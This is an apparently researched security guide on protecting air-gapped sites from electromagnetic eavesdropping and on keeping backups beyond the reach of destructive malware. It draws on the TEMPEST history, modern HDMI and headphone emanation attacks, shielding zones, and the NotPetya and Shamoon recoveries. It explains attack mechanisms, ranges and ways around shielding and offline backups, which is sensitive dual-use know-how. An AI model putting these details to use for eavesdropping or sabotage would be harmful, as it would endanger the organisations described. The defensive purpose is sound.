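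Banning phones and watches from the room removes the receivers that staff carry, though Guri notes in the SmartAttack paper that these bans are hard to enforce. Security cameras should be on a separate network and face away from screens. The site can also remove possible transmitters, starting with speakers and unneeded monitors. Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing copper video cables with optical fibre, which does not radiate in the same way. They also suggest wireless video links, but these would defeat the purpose of an air gap.

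Detecting covert transmissions is less dependable. According to Guri's survey, monitoring for unusual signals produces many false alarms because ordinary computers and screens radiate all the time. Software on the computer can watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a USB device that switches on and off hundreds of times, but malware with administrator rights may be able to disable this software. TEMPEST-LoRa is especially hard to spot because its transmissions closely resemble ordinary LoRa traffic.

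## Shielding and spacing equipment against emanations

An attacker can use a side channel without malware because a computer's ordinary operation produces the signal. Each time a circuit switches between voltages, the changing current creates an electromagnetic field that varies with the data, and attached cables act as antennas. Listening leaves no trace on the computer, so the owner has to prevent it rather than rely on detecting it.

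### Reading machines from across the street

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter messages with a mixing device from the Bell telephone company. A Bell researcher testing one noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced. The spikes revealed the text of the message. According to the NSA's declassified history *TEMPEST*, the army's Signal Corps demanded proof that this could work outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up in a New York building about 80 feet (24 metres) across the street from an army cipher centre and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text.

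Bell then built a version with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it because it trapped heat and was hard to operate and repair. When American agencies returned to the problem in the 1950s, every cipher machine they tested radiated. One fix made all the relays in a teleprinter operate at once, so each character produced a single spike instead of five. But the size of the spike varied by character, so analysts could still read it quickly.

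In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first unclassified study of the radiation from computer screens. Screens then drew the picture line by line with an electron beam, and the voltage that controlled the beam's brightness gave off a radio signal much like a television broadcast. An ordinary television could display the picture once van Eck supplied the timing pulses that mark the start of each line and frame. The extra parts cost about $15, and the method worked from hundreds of metres away.

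HDMI cables, which connect most monitors today, are harder to read, partly because their ten-bit code can turn nearly identical colours into very different signals. They also send every bit on two wires with opposite voltages, whose fields should cancel out, but in practice the voltages are slightly out of step and a weak signal escapes. An affordable radio takes at most about 50 million measurements a second, while each colour channel may carry a billion bits a second, so each measurement blends 20 or more bits.

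In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct the most likely picture directly from the radio measurements, without first separating the bits. They ran text-recognition software on the original and recovered pictures and counted the characters that differed. Existing eavesdropping software got 92% of characters wrong. The network got 35% wrong after training on real recordings, and 30% when it had first trained on simulated ones. A person could guess many of the wrong characters from context.

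When training started with simulated signals, the network needed only a tenth of the real recordings to reach 35%. An attacker can therefore do most of the preparation without any equipment like the target's. The network did worse on unfamiliar typefaces but recovered after a little more training. It got half the characters wrong in one test at a screen resolution it had not trained on. HDMI allows a limited number of resolutions, so an attacker could train a network for each.

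The antenna stood close to the cable, so the experiment tested how well the text could be read, not from how far away. For range, Fernández and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Pieterjan De Meulemeester and others eavesdropped on a high-definition display from 80 metres. Fernández's team also found that adding faint noise to the picture made most of the recovered text illegible, and that a shaded background made their neural network fail completely. But the network had not been trained on screens altered in these ways, and one that had might do better.

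### Transmitting at a device to make it leak

Low-frequency signals such as speech are normally safe from this kind of eavesdropping, because an antenna works well only if it is a fair fraction of a wavelength long, and a 2 kHz electrical signal has a wavelength of 150 km. *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called InjectEave that gets around this limit by having the eavesdropper transmit as well as listen.

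The attacker beams a steady radio signal, the carrier, at a pair of headphones. The cable picks it up and feeds it into the amplifier, where it meets the audio. No amplifier is perfectly linear, so its output includes a small term proportional to the square of its input. If s is the audio and c the carrier, that term is

(s + c)² = s² + c² + 2sc

The product 2sc is a copy of the carrier whose strength follows the audio, as in AM radio. At 940 MHz the wavelength is only 32 cm, so the headphone cable radiates this copy well. The attacker receives it, removes the carrier and cleans up the speech with a neural network. When Yan and colleagues listened to the same types of components without transmitting a carrier, they detected nothing.

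The attack's range depends on what counts as success. At ordinary power, about 63 milliwatts, it detected a steady tone in one pair of wireless headphones from 6 metres in a sixth of the trials. It recovered 94% of spoken words at 50 cm but only 4% at 5 metres. Yan and colleagues report audible speech from up to 30 metres with a $415 amplifier that raised the power to 10 watts. Because the signal has to travel to the headphones and back, their formula predicts that 158 times the power will extend the range only about 3.5 times, to 21 metres. They support the 30-metre figure with recordings rather than a word count, so an assessor should treat it as an upper limit for that equipment.

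In separate wall tests at a hotel and an office, the attack recovered speech through 30 cm of solid concrete, with the attacker a little over a metre from the headphones. Concrete cut the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about four, while glass and wood cut it by less than half.

InjectEave threatens conversations more than files, since nobody has yet shown that it can steal documents from an isolated computer. It also worked on a desk phone, and the attackers could switch from listening to transmitting a cloned voice into the victim's headset. Its range was only about 30 cm for microphones, which produce much weaker electrical signals than headphones. Defenders can easily detect the attack's 10-watt carrier with a receiver tuned to the right frequency. Twisting the two wires of an audio cable around each other is a cheap precaution that cut the leak by a factor of about 12 in one test.

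### Distance and zones

The simplest protection is to keep listeners away. In the early 1950s, US signals intelligence sites had to control the ground for 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once to mask the signals, or obtain a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone most sites could maintain.

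Distance protects a site only if its owner can act against eavesdroppers in the surrounding space. In 1962 an American officer in Japan, checking the 200-foot zone around a small cipher centre, found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street. The Japanese government controlled the hospital, and by the next day the antenna had disappeared. US guidance now calls the area where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the owner has legal authority to find and remove a device, "inspectable space".

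Germany publishes its zones in unusual detail. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, from the German cyber security agency, matches the distance to the edge of the controlled area with the equipment a site may use:

| Zone | Distance to the boundary | Equipment for SECRET | Equipment for CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 device |
| 1 | 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
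| 2 | 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| 3 | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

Many unmodified commercial products already meet the requirements for a Zone 3 device. Below 8 metres, the agency decides case by case.

These distances can include the effect of shielding. Every 20 decibels (dB) of shielding cuts field strength to a tenth, the same reduction as a tenfold increase in distance in open space. A metal enclosure that provides 20 dB therefore makes 15 metres count as 150, which moves the site from Zone 0 to Zone 2. BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* states that only metal shields efficiently and that ordinary walls are no significant obstacle, as the InjectEave tests confirmed.

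NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A, the strictest, is for equipment that an attacker could get within about a metre of, for example from the next room. Level B is for distances of about 20 metres and Level C for about 100 metres, or the equivalent in shielding. The American Levels I, II and III also run from the highest containment of signals to the lowest, according to NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system*.

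Governments keep the permitted signal strengths secret. BSI discloses classified details of its tests only to manufacturers that show a legitimate interest and meet security conditions. Canada reissued its guidance in March 2025 as a protected publication, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Emission Security (EMSEC) Guidance ITSG-11A* (2025). An outside assessor therefore cannot calculate how much margin a Level B computer has against a modern receiver without the national authority's help.

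### Wiring, power and fibre

A controlled zone does not help if a wire carries the signal out of it. In 1951 the CIA read plain text from the wartime mixer a quarter of a mile down its signal line. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* notes that heating pipes and air-conditioning ducts can also pick up emanations and carry them a long way with little loss, so it requires the owner to control all such infrastructure throughout the zone. Tenants who share a building usually can't do this, so they must use Level A equipment or a shielded enclosure with a filter on every outgoing line.

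The next step is to keep secret and ordinary wiring apart. American practice calls equipment that handles unencrypted secrets "red" and everything else "black". NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the US committee then responsible for such systems, recommends 50 cm between a red processor and any black equipment, power line, or pipe or wire that leaves the inspectable space. That figure is for the best-protected equipment in the smallest zone. An assessor can check the distance with a tape measure, and should look especially for telephone or network cables added later.

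Power lines need filters because every machine in the building shares them. A filter passes the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and blocks the much faster signals from data. Slow variations are harder to remove. For example, the voltage on old cipher machines' power lines changed with the number of moving rotors, and engineers tried to prevent this with batteries and motor-driven generators, without much success.

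Optical fibre, unlike copper, does not pick up radio signals from nearby equipment. But the electronics at each end still radiate, and some fibre cables contain a steel strand for strength, which can conduct a signal out of the building.

### Shielded equipment and shielded rooms

Shielded equipment has a metal case, filtered connections and tightly shielded cables. *Long Range Detection of Emanation from HDMI Cables*, by Bari, Roy Chowdhury and Sen, compared three commercial cables in 2023. The unshielded cable usually gave off by far the strongest signals, but adding a second layer of shielding to a cable made almost no difference. BSI approves a computer, screen, keyboard and mouse as one set, so replacing even the mouse means the new set has to be tested.

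When equipment can't meet the limit for its zone, the site can put it in a metal room. Suppose a receiver can pick up a video cable's signal from 208 metres, the longest range that the TrojPix malware achieved, and the room provides 60 dB of shielding. Sixty decibels cut the field strength by a factor of 10^(60/20), or 1,000. Field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so the range also falls by a factor of 1,000:

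208 m ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.2 m

This estimate holds only in the far field, where the waves form a regular pattern. For a cable 1.5 metres long radiating at 742 MHz, the strongest frequency that Bari and colleagues found, the far field starts at about 11 metres by a standard rule. At 0.2 metres the field changes irregularly over short distances, and its magnetic part may pass through the metal more easily than the calculation assumes. An assessor should take the result to mean only "close to the wall of the room" and still keep strangers several metres away. Reflections in a corridor can also carry a signal further than it would travel in open space.

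### How signals get out of a metal room

A declassified NSA specification for shielded rooms requires at least 100 dB of attenuation between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. Metal shielding easily achieves this at high frequencies. A field entering copper falls to 37% of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which is about 0.007 mm at 100 MHz. A sheet 1 mm thick is about 150 skin depths thick, so almost nothing gets through it.

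At 10 Hz, however, the skin depth in copper is 21 mm, so a slowly changing magnetic field passes through the same sheet almost undiminished. Two methods that Mordechai Guri and his colleagues published in 2018 exploit this. Both need malware that varies the processor's workload, which makes the current it draws and the magnetic field around it rise and fall. ODINI sent up to 40 bits per second to a magnetic sensor 1 to 1.5 metres away, despite a metal enclosure. MAGNETO sent up to 5 bits per second to a phone's compass sensor, even when the phone was in a shielding bag, but only across a distance of 12.5 cm.

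Thick plates of special magnetic alloys can block such fields, but keeping receivers farther away is cheaper. Near a small source, a magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance it has a thousandth of the strength and a millionth of the power. If ODINI can send a 256-bit key over 1.5 metres in 6.4 seconds, then over 15 metres an attacker who slowed the signal in proportion to the lost power would need about 74 days.

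Most shielded rooms probably have a more ordinary weakness, the door. A narrow gap leaks strongly once its length is a sizeable fraction of a wavelength. By a common engineering estimate, a gap 1 cm long limits a room to about 26 dB of shielding at 742 MHz, however good its walls are. The range in the earlier example would then be about 10 metres instead of 0.2. Doors rely on strips of springy metal to close such gaps, but these strips bend, corrode and collect dirt.

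A single copper wire can also undo the shielding. Fibre enters the room through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves below a certain frequency. If somebody later pushes a copper wire through the tube, the wire picks up signals inside the room and radiates them outside. The owner should therefore measure the room's attenuation regularly and after any building work.

People also resist working in shielded rooms. American staff overseas called theirs "meat lockers" and sometimes left the doors open. Metal shielding does little against a microphone already inside the room. The NSA found that an ordinary telephone left off the hook could pick up enough machine noise to reveal a message, and that soundproof tiles made eavesdropping easier by removing echoes.

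### What a cleverer listener gains

Better signal processing has extended the range at which ordinary radios can detect emanations. Using a simple test for strong signals, Bari and colleagues could tell whether an HDMI cable was active with about 95% accuracy from 4 metres. A neural network was as accurate from 22.5 metres. In open space, the simple test would need a signal 15 dB stronger to match that range. The network did not read the screen, but the result shows that a boundary based on older methods can be several times too small.

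A listener can also use knowledge of what the target is likely to display, as Deep-TEMPEST did. It made more mistakes with rare symbols such as τ and π because its training data contained few of them. Such knowledge helps with English prose, where most of a word is enough to guess the rest, but not with a random password, where each character has to come from the signal itself.

Adding up repeated copies of a signal is more powerful, because a monitor typically sends the same still picture 60 times a second. A page that stays on the screen for ten seconds gives 600 copies, enough to extend the 0.2-metre range in the example to about 5 metres. A listener needs a million copies, or 4.6 hours of an unchanging screen, to cancel 60 dB of shielding. Cancelling 80 dB would take 19 days, and 100 dB more than five years. Throughout, the listener would have to track the screen's timing to within a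 few billionths of a second, using a signal too faint to see.

A room with 60 dB of shielding weakens InjectEave's signal by 120 dB, because the signal must pass through the shield twice. To keep the 30-metre range with the same receiver, an attacker would have to raise the transmitter's power from 10 watts to 10 trillion watts, about three times the world's average electricity output. Yan and colleagues warn that a well-resourced attacker can overcome shielding by raising the power, but moving closer or finding a gap in the door would be far more practical.

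Noise and distance therefore limit what even a perfect eavesdropper can recover, but the limit depends on how long the same secret stays available. A site can shorten that time at almost no cost by setting monitors to switch off when not in use.

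## Keeping backups that destructive malware cannot reach

A backup is easier to isolate than a working network because it only has to survive until somebody needs it, while a power station behind an air gap still needs updates, repairs and visitors. An attacker can destroy a backup without getting any data out, so protecting it depends on keeping malware from reaching it.

Many backups stay connected, and attackers look for them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Inhibit System Recovery* lists many malware families that delete shadow copies, the snapshots Windows keeps on the computer itself. UT Austin RSOC's *Ransomware against schools is down. Against universities, it is up* (2026) quotes Mount Royal University in Canada as saying in July 2026 that intruders deleted stored files "to impede our recovery". Keeping backups at a second data centre may not protect them. *They deleted the backups at both data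 centres*, a blog post by the vendor Everywan, describes an August 2026 warning from American and South Korean agencies that the Gunra ransomware attackers had deleted backups at a primary and a recovery site.

### How Maersk lost every copy but one

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through a compromised update to a tax program. The United States blamed Russia's military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but no key could restore the files. It infected the Danish shipping company Maersk through an office in Odessa where a finance executive had asked for the tax program, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018).

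NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw and stole login credentials from each computer it infected. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, said an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to the Odessa server the day before. The first credential NotPetya stole therefore gave it access to the rest of the network. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, Banks says it infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications.

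Maersk had backups of almost all its servers, three to seven days old, but no backups of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that recorded who could log in and what each person could use. These servers constantly copied their data to one another, so the company counted on each as a backup for the rest. That arrangement protects against the failure of one machine, but not against malware that reaches them all. Without a domain controller, staff could not use the other backups. The index to the backups was also on an infected server, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

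After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, staff found one undamaged domain controller in West Africa. A power cut had disconnected it before NotPetya arrived. WIRED says it was in Ghana, and that an employee carried its hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London. Banks and Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year later, both say it was in Lagos, Nigeria. The handover in Nigeria may explain why the accounts differ. All agree that the machine survived by luck, and Banks thinks its survival saved up to four weeks.

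How long the recovery took depends on what counts as recovered. Powell says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that restoring the login system alone took nine days. Maersk's chairman said staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte, whose consultants helped with the recovery, gives five weeks for the whole rebuild in *Delivering sustainable transformation*, and Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online. During the outage, 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals stopped working, and staff took bookings by WhatsApp.

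The cost is just as uncertain. Maersk put it at $250–300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). In 2019 Banks put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he put the cost of the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue, at $700 million. If both of his figures are right, the total was more than $1 billion.

### Saudi Aramco and Bank Sepah

Five years earlier, isolation had protected live systems at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped computers there. The company counted about 30,000 damaged machines. *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*, from the American think tank CFR, gives 35,000 and reports that US intelligence sources blamed Iran. Oil production continued because it ran on isolated networks, according to the company's account in Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi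 Aramco Computers* (2012). Maersk had no such barrier. Some of its IT executives had warned in 2016 that malware could spread across its network, but the company never completed the redesign they proposed.

Aramco's offices recovered slowly. The company announced on 27 August that its main internal network was working again, but CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) reports that it took five months to bring the system back online. Aramco bought 50,000 hard drives from factories in Southeast Asia and paid extra to get them ahead of other customers. A company that couldn't afford to do this could have had perfect backups but no drives to restore them to.

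Offline backups helped Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, recover from a cyberattack during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at the bank's software supplier, Dotin, described the attack in a post summarised in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says*. On 17 June the main data centre failed and its stored data appeared to be corrupted. Engineers switched to the recovery site and found the same damage. They rebuilt the card service from partial offline backups and had basic functions working by 20 June, though full recovery took until 27 June.

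Pasargad, another bank hit in the attack, restored limited services a day before Sepah because it already had a data centre in a suitcase that could process card payments separately. Dotin makes the suitcase, so Amouzegar had a reason to praise it. He also said that a bank of Sepah's size would lose more than 30 million transactions if it lost a single day's data. A bank can recover from offline copies, but it loses anything recorded after the last copy unless another record survives.

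### What offline and immutable copies depend on

An offline copy, such as a tape in a safe, has no connection to any network. An immutable copy stays connected, but software or hardware prevents anyone from changing or deleting it before a set date.

Offline copies depend on the people who rotate the disks or tapes. If a busy technician leaves last week's disk plugged in, the copy is online again and no alarm goes off. An assessor should check for this by arriving unannounced and counting the disks on the shelf. Even a careful technician has to connect a disk to update it. If that takes four hours a week, the disk is exposed 2.4% of the time. With two disks used in turn, a sudden attack can destroy only one of them.

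Immutable copies depend on the storage system's code, its administrator accounts and its clock. A flaw in the code might let an intruder remove the lock that prevents deletion. Some products let a privileged administrator lift the lock. Others let no one lift it, but an administrator may still be able to erase the whole device or close the cloud account that holds the copy. If a lock expires on 1 March and an intruder sets the clock to 2 March, badly designed software will let the intruder delete the copy. To check for these weaknesses, an assessor can make a locked test copy, log in with the most powerful account, move the clock forward and try to delete the copy. Write-once tapes and discs give stronger protection if the hardware itself prevents overwriting.

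CCB (2026), Belgium's cyber security agency, recommends immutable backups as the primary defence against data-wiping malware, and tells organisations to isolate their backup systems as soon as they detect an attack. Immutable copies have the advantage that a computer can make them every hour without anyone having to remember. But isolating backups after detection may be too late. NotPetya took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank, while Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its own network. Powell says in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that "there is no such thing as online backup any more", and he prefers copies that are already disconnected.

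Most organisations should keep both kinds. Greater skill could help an attacker find a flaw in the storage code or steal an administrator's password, but malware still cannot reach a tape on a shelf unless the attacker persuades someone to connect it.

### How many copies to keep, and how to test them

A common rule calls for three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. But having several copies is not enough. Everywan, writing about the wiping of Romania's land registry, argues that if one set of administrator credentials can erase the live data and every copy, the owner has only one backup with replicas. *Ransomware*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), describes a company that used the same password on all its servers and kept its backups on the same network, where the attackers encrypted them too.

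A medium-sized company might use this schedule:

| Copy | When staff or software make it | Where it stays | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Every night | A separate storage system with its own administrators and passwords | 30 days |
| Offline, weekly | Every Sunday, connected only during copying | A locked room in another building | 8 weeks |
| Offline, monthly | The first day of each month, connected only during copying | Another town | 2 years |

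The company also needs an offline recovery kit with everything the other backups depend on: a copy of the login system, the index to the backups, software installers, encryption keys and a printed plan. Encryption protects the data if a tape is stolen, but the company cannot read its own tapes if the only key was on the destroyed network.

Backups can fail when they are needed. A study by DATA REVERSE, a data recovery firm that profits from such failures, found that companies were too optimistic about their ability to recover. Euro Security's *Many companies overestimate their ability to recover from a cyberattack* (2026) lists damaged indexes and altered snapshots among the causes of failure. Staff should therefore restore a random selection of files every month. Twice a year, they should rebuild the login system from the offline copy, on computers with no link to the office, and time the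 work against Powell's suggested target of 24 hours. Once a year, they should restore a complete service, such as payroll, and have the people who use it confirm that it works.

### When the intruders are older than the backups

If intruders wait 60 days after entering a network before wiping it, and the company keeps backups for only 30 days, the oldest surviving backup dates from a month after the break-in. Every backup may therefore contain the intruders' malware, and restoring a whole computer from any of them could let the intruders back in.

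Intruders can realistically wait 60 days before destroying data. Russia-linked hackers entered a Ukrainian logistics company on 16 July 2025 and wiped its data 63 days later, on 17 September, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (2026). If the company had kept only 30 days of copies, the oldest would have dated from 18 August. The schedule above would also have kept a copy from 1 July, before the intruders arrived. Going back two years takes only 32 weekly and monthly copies, about as many as the nightly copies needed to go back one month.

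Restoring the 1 July copy would have lost 78 days of orders, which no logistics company could accept. Staff can avoid this by restoring programs and data separately. They rebuild the computers from installers that predate the intrusion or come fresh from the vendor, apply current security fixes, and then load the latest undamaged data. A table of orders does not run as a program, but documents can carry malicious code, so staff need to clean them before loading them.

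The login system is harder because it mixes useful records with settings that intruders may have changed. Staff can compare the latest version with the July copy and find out who created each new administrator account. Before reconnecting anything, they should delete any account that nobody can explain.

### How long a large restore takes

The slowest link sets the minimum time for copying data back. Copying 500 terabytes (4 × 10¹⁵ bits) over a connection of 10 billion bits per second takes 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days. If checking the data and handling many small files halve the speed, it takes more than nine days. An assessor should use the speed measured in the last restore test rather than the advertised speed.

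Distance can matter more than the amount of data. Maersk's surviving domain controller held several hundred gigabytes, which would have taken days to send over the office's internet link. At 10 million bits per second, for example, 300 gigabytes takes about 2.8 days. The flight from Nigeria to London took six and a half hours.

Reinstalling the computers takes time too. Maersk's staff in Copenhagen lined up laptops 20 at a time on cafeteria tables and installed Windows from USB drives. If each batch took two hours, reinstalling 45,000 computers in ten days would require running 19 batches at once, day and night. Banks had planned to send out the new software on USB drives, but no shop had enough of them.

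Smaller organisations can recover faster. When ransomware infected 26 Romanian hospitals in 2024, most were back online within five days because they had fairly recent copies of their data, according to Business Today (2026). The hospitals worked on paper in the meantime. If an organisation estimates that a restore would take longer than it can work without computers, it should shorten the restore, for which it can bring back the most urgent services first or keep a small standby system like Pasargad's suitcase.

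### What a patient attacker could do

Malware that waits can attack offline copies while they are connected. On an infected backup server, it could damage each disk that staff plug in, then show the correct files whenever that server reads the disk, so a restore test there would pass. With the schedule above, it could ruin all eight weekly disks within eight weeks. Staff should run restore tests on a separate computer that has never connected to the network. Write-once media also help, because malware cannot alter an old copy even when somebody connects it.

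The attacker could instead corrupt the live data slowly, so that the backup system copies the errors. Old copies then help only if somebody notices the errors while an accurate copy still exists. Suppose a land registry checks a random sample of its records against paper deeds. If the attacker has altered 1% of the records, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only 0.01%, the registry must check about 30,000 records for the same chance. A skilled attacker would therefore change only a few valuable records, so the registry should check valuable records more often. It should also keep an offline log of every change, which would let staff undo the false entries without losing the genuine ones.

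The restore is the last point at which malware can reach the backups, when tired staff connect the surviving copies to damaged systems. Malware still in Bank Sepah's systems prevented engineers from restoring the backups, according to Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad*, which relied on an Iranian news site. Maersk confiscated all its old computer equipment from the recovery centre for fear of reinfection, and its staff worked on laptops from local shops. A site should likewise restore onto a new network with no link to the old one. Before using its only surviving copy, it should set the disk or tape to read-only, duplicate it on a clean computer and return the original to the safe.
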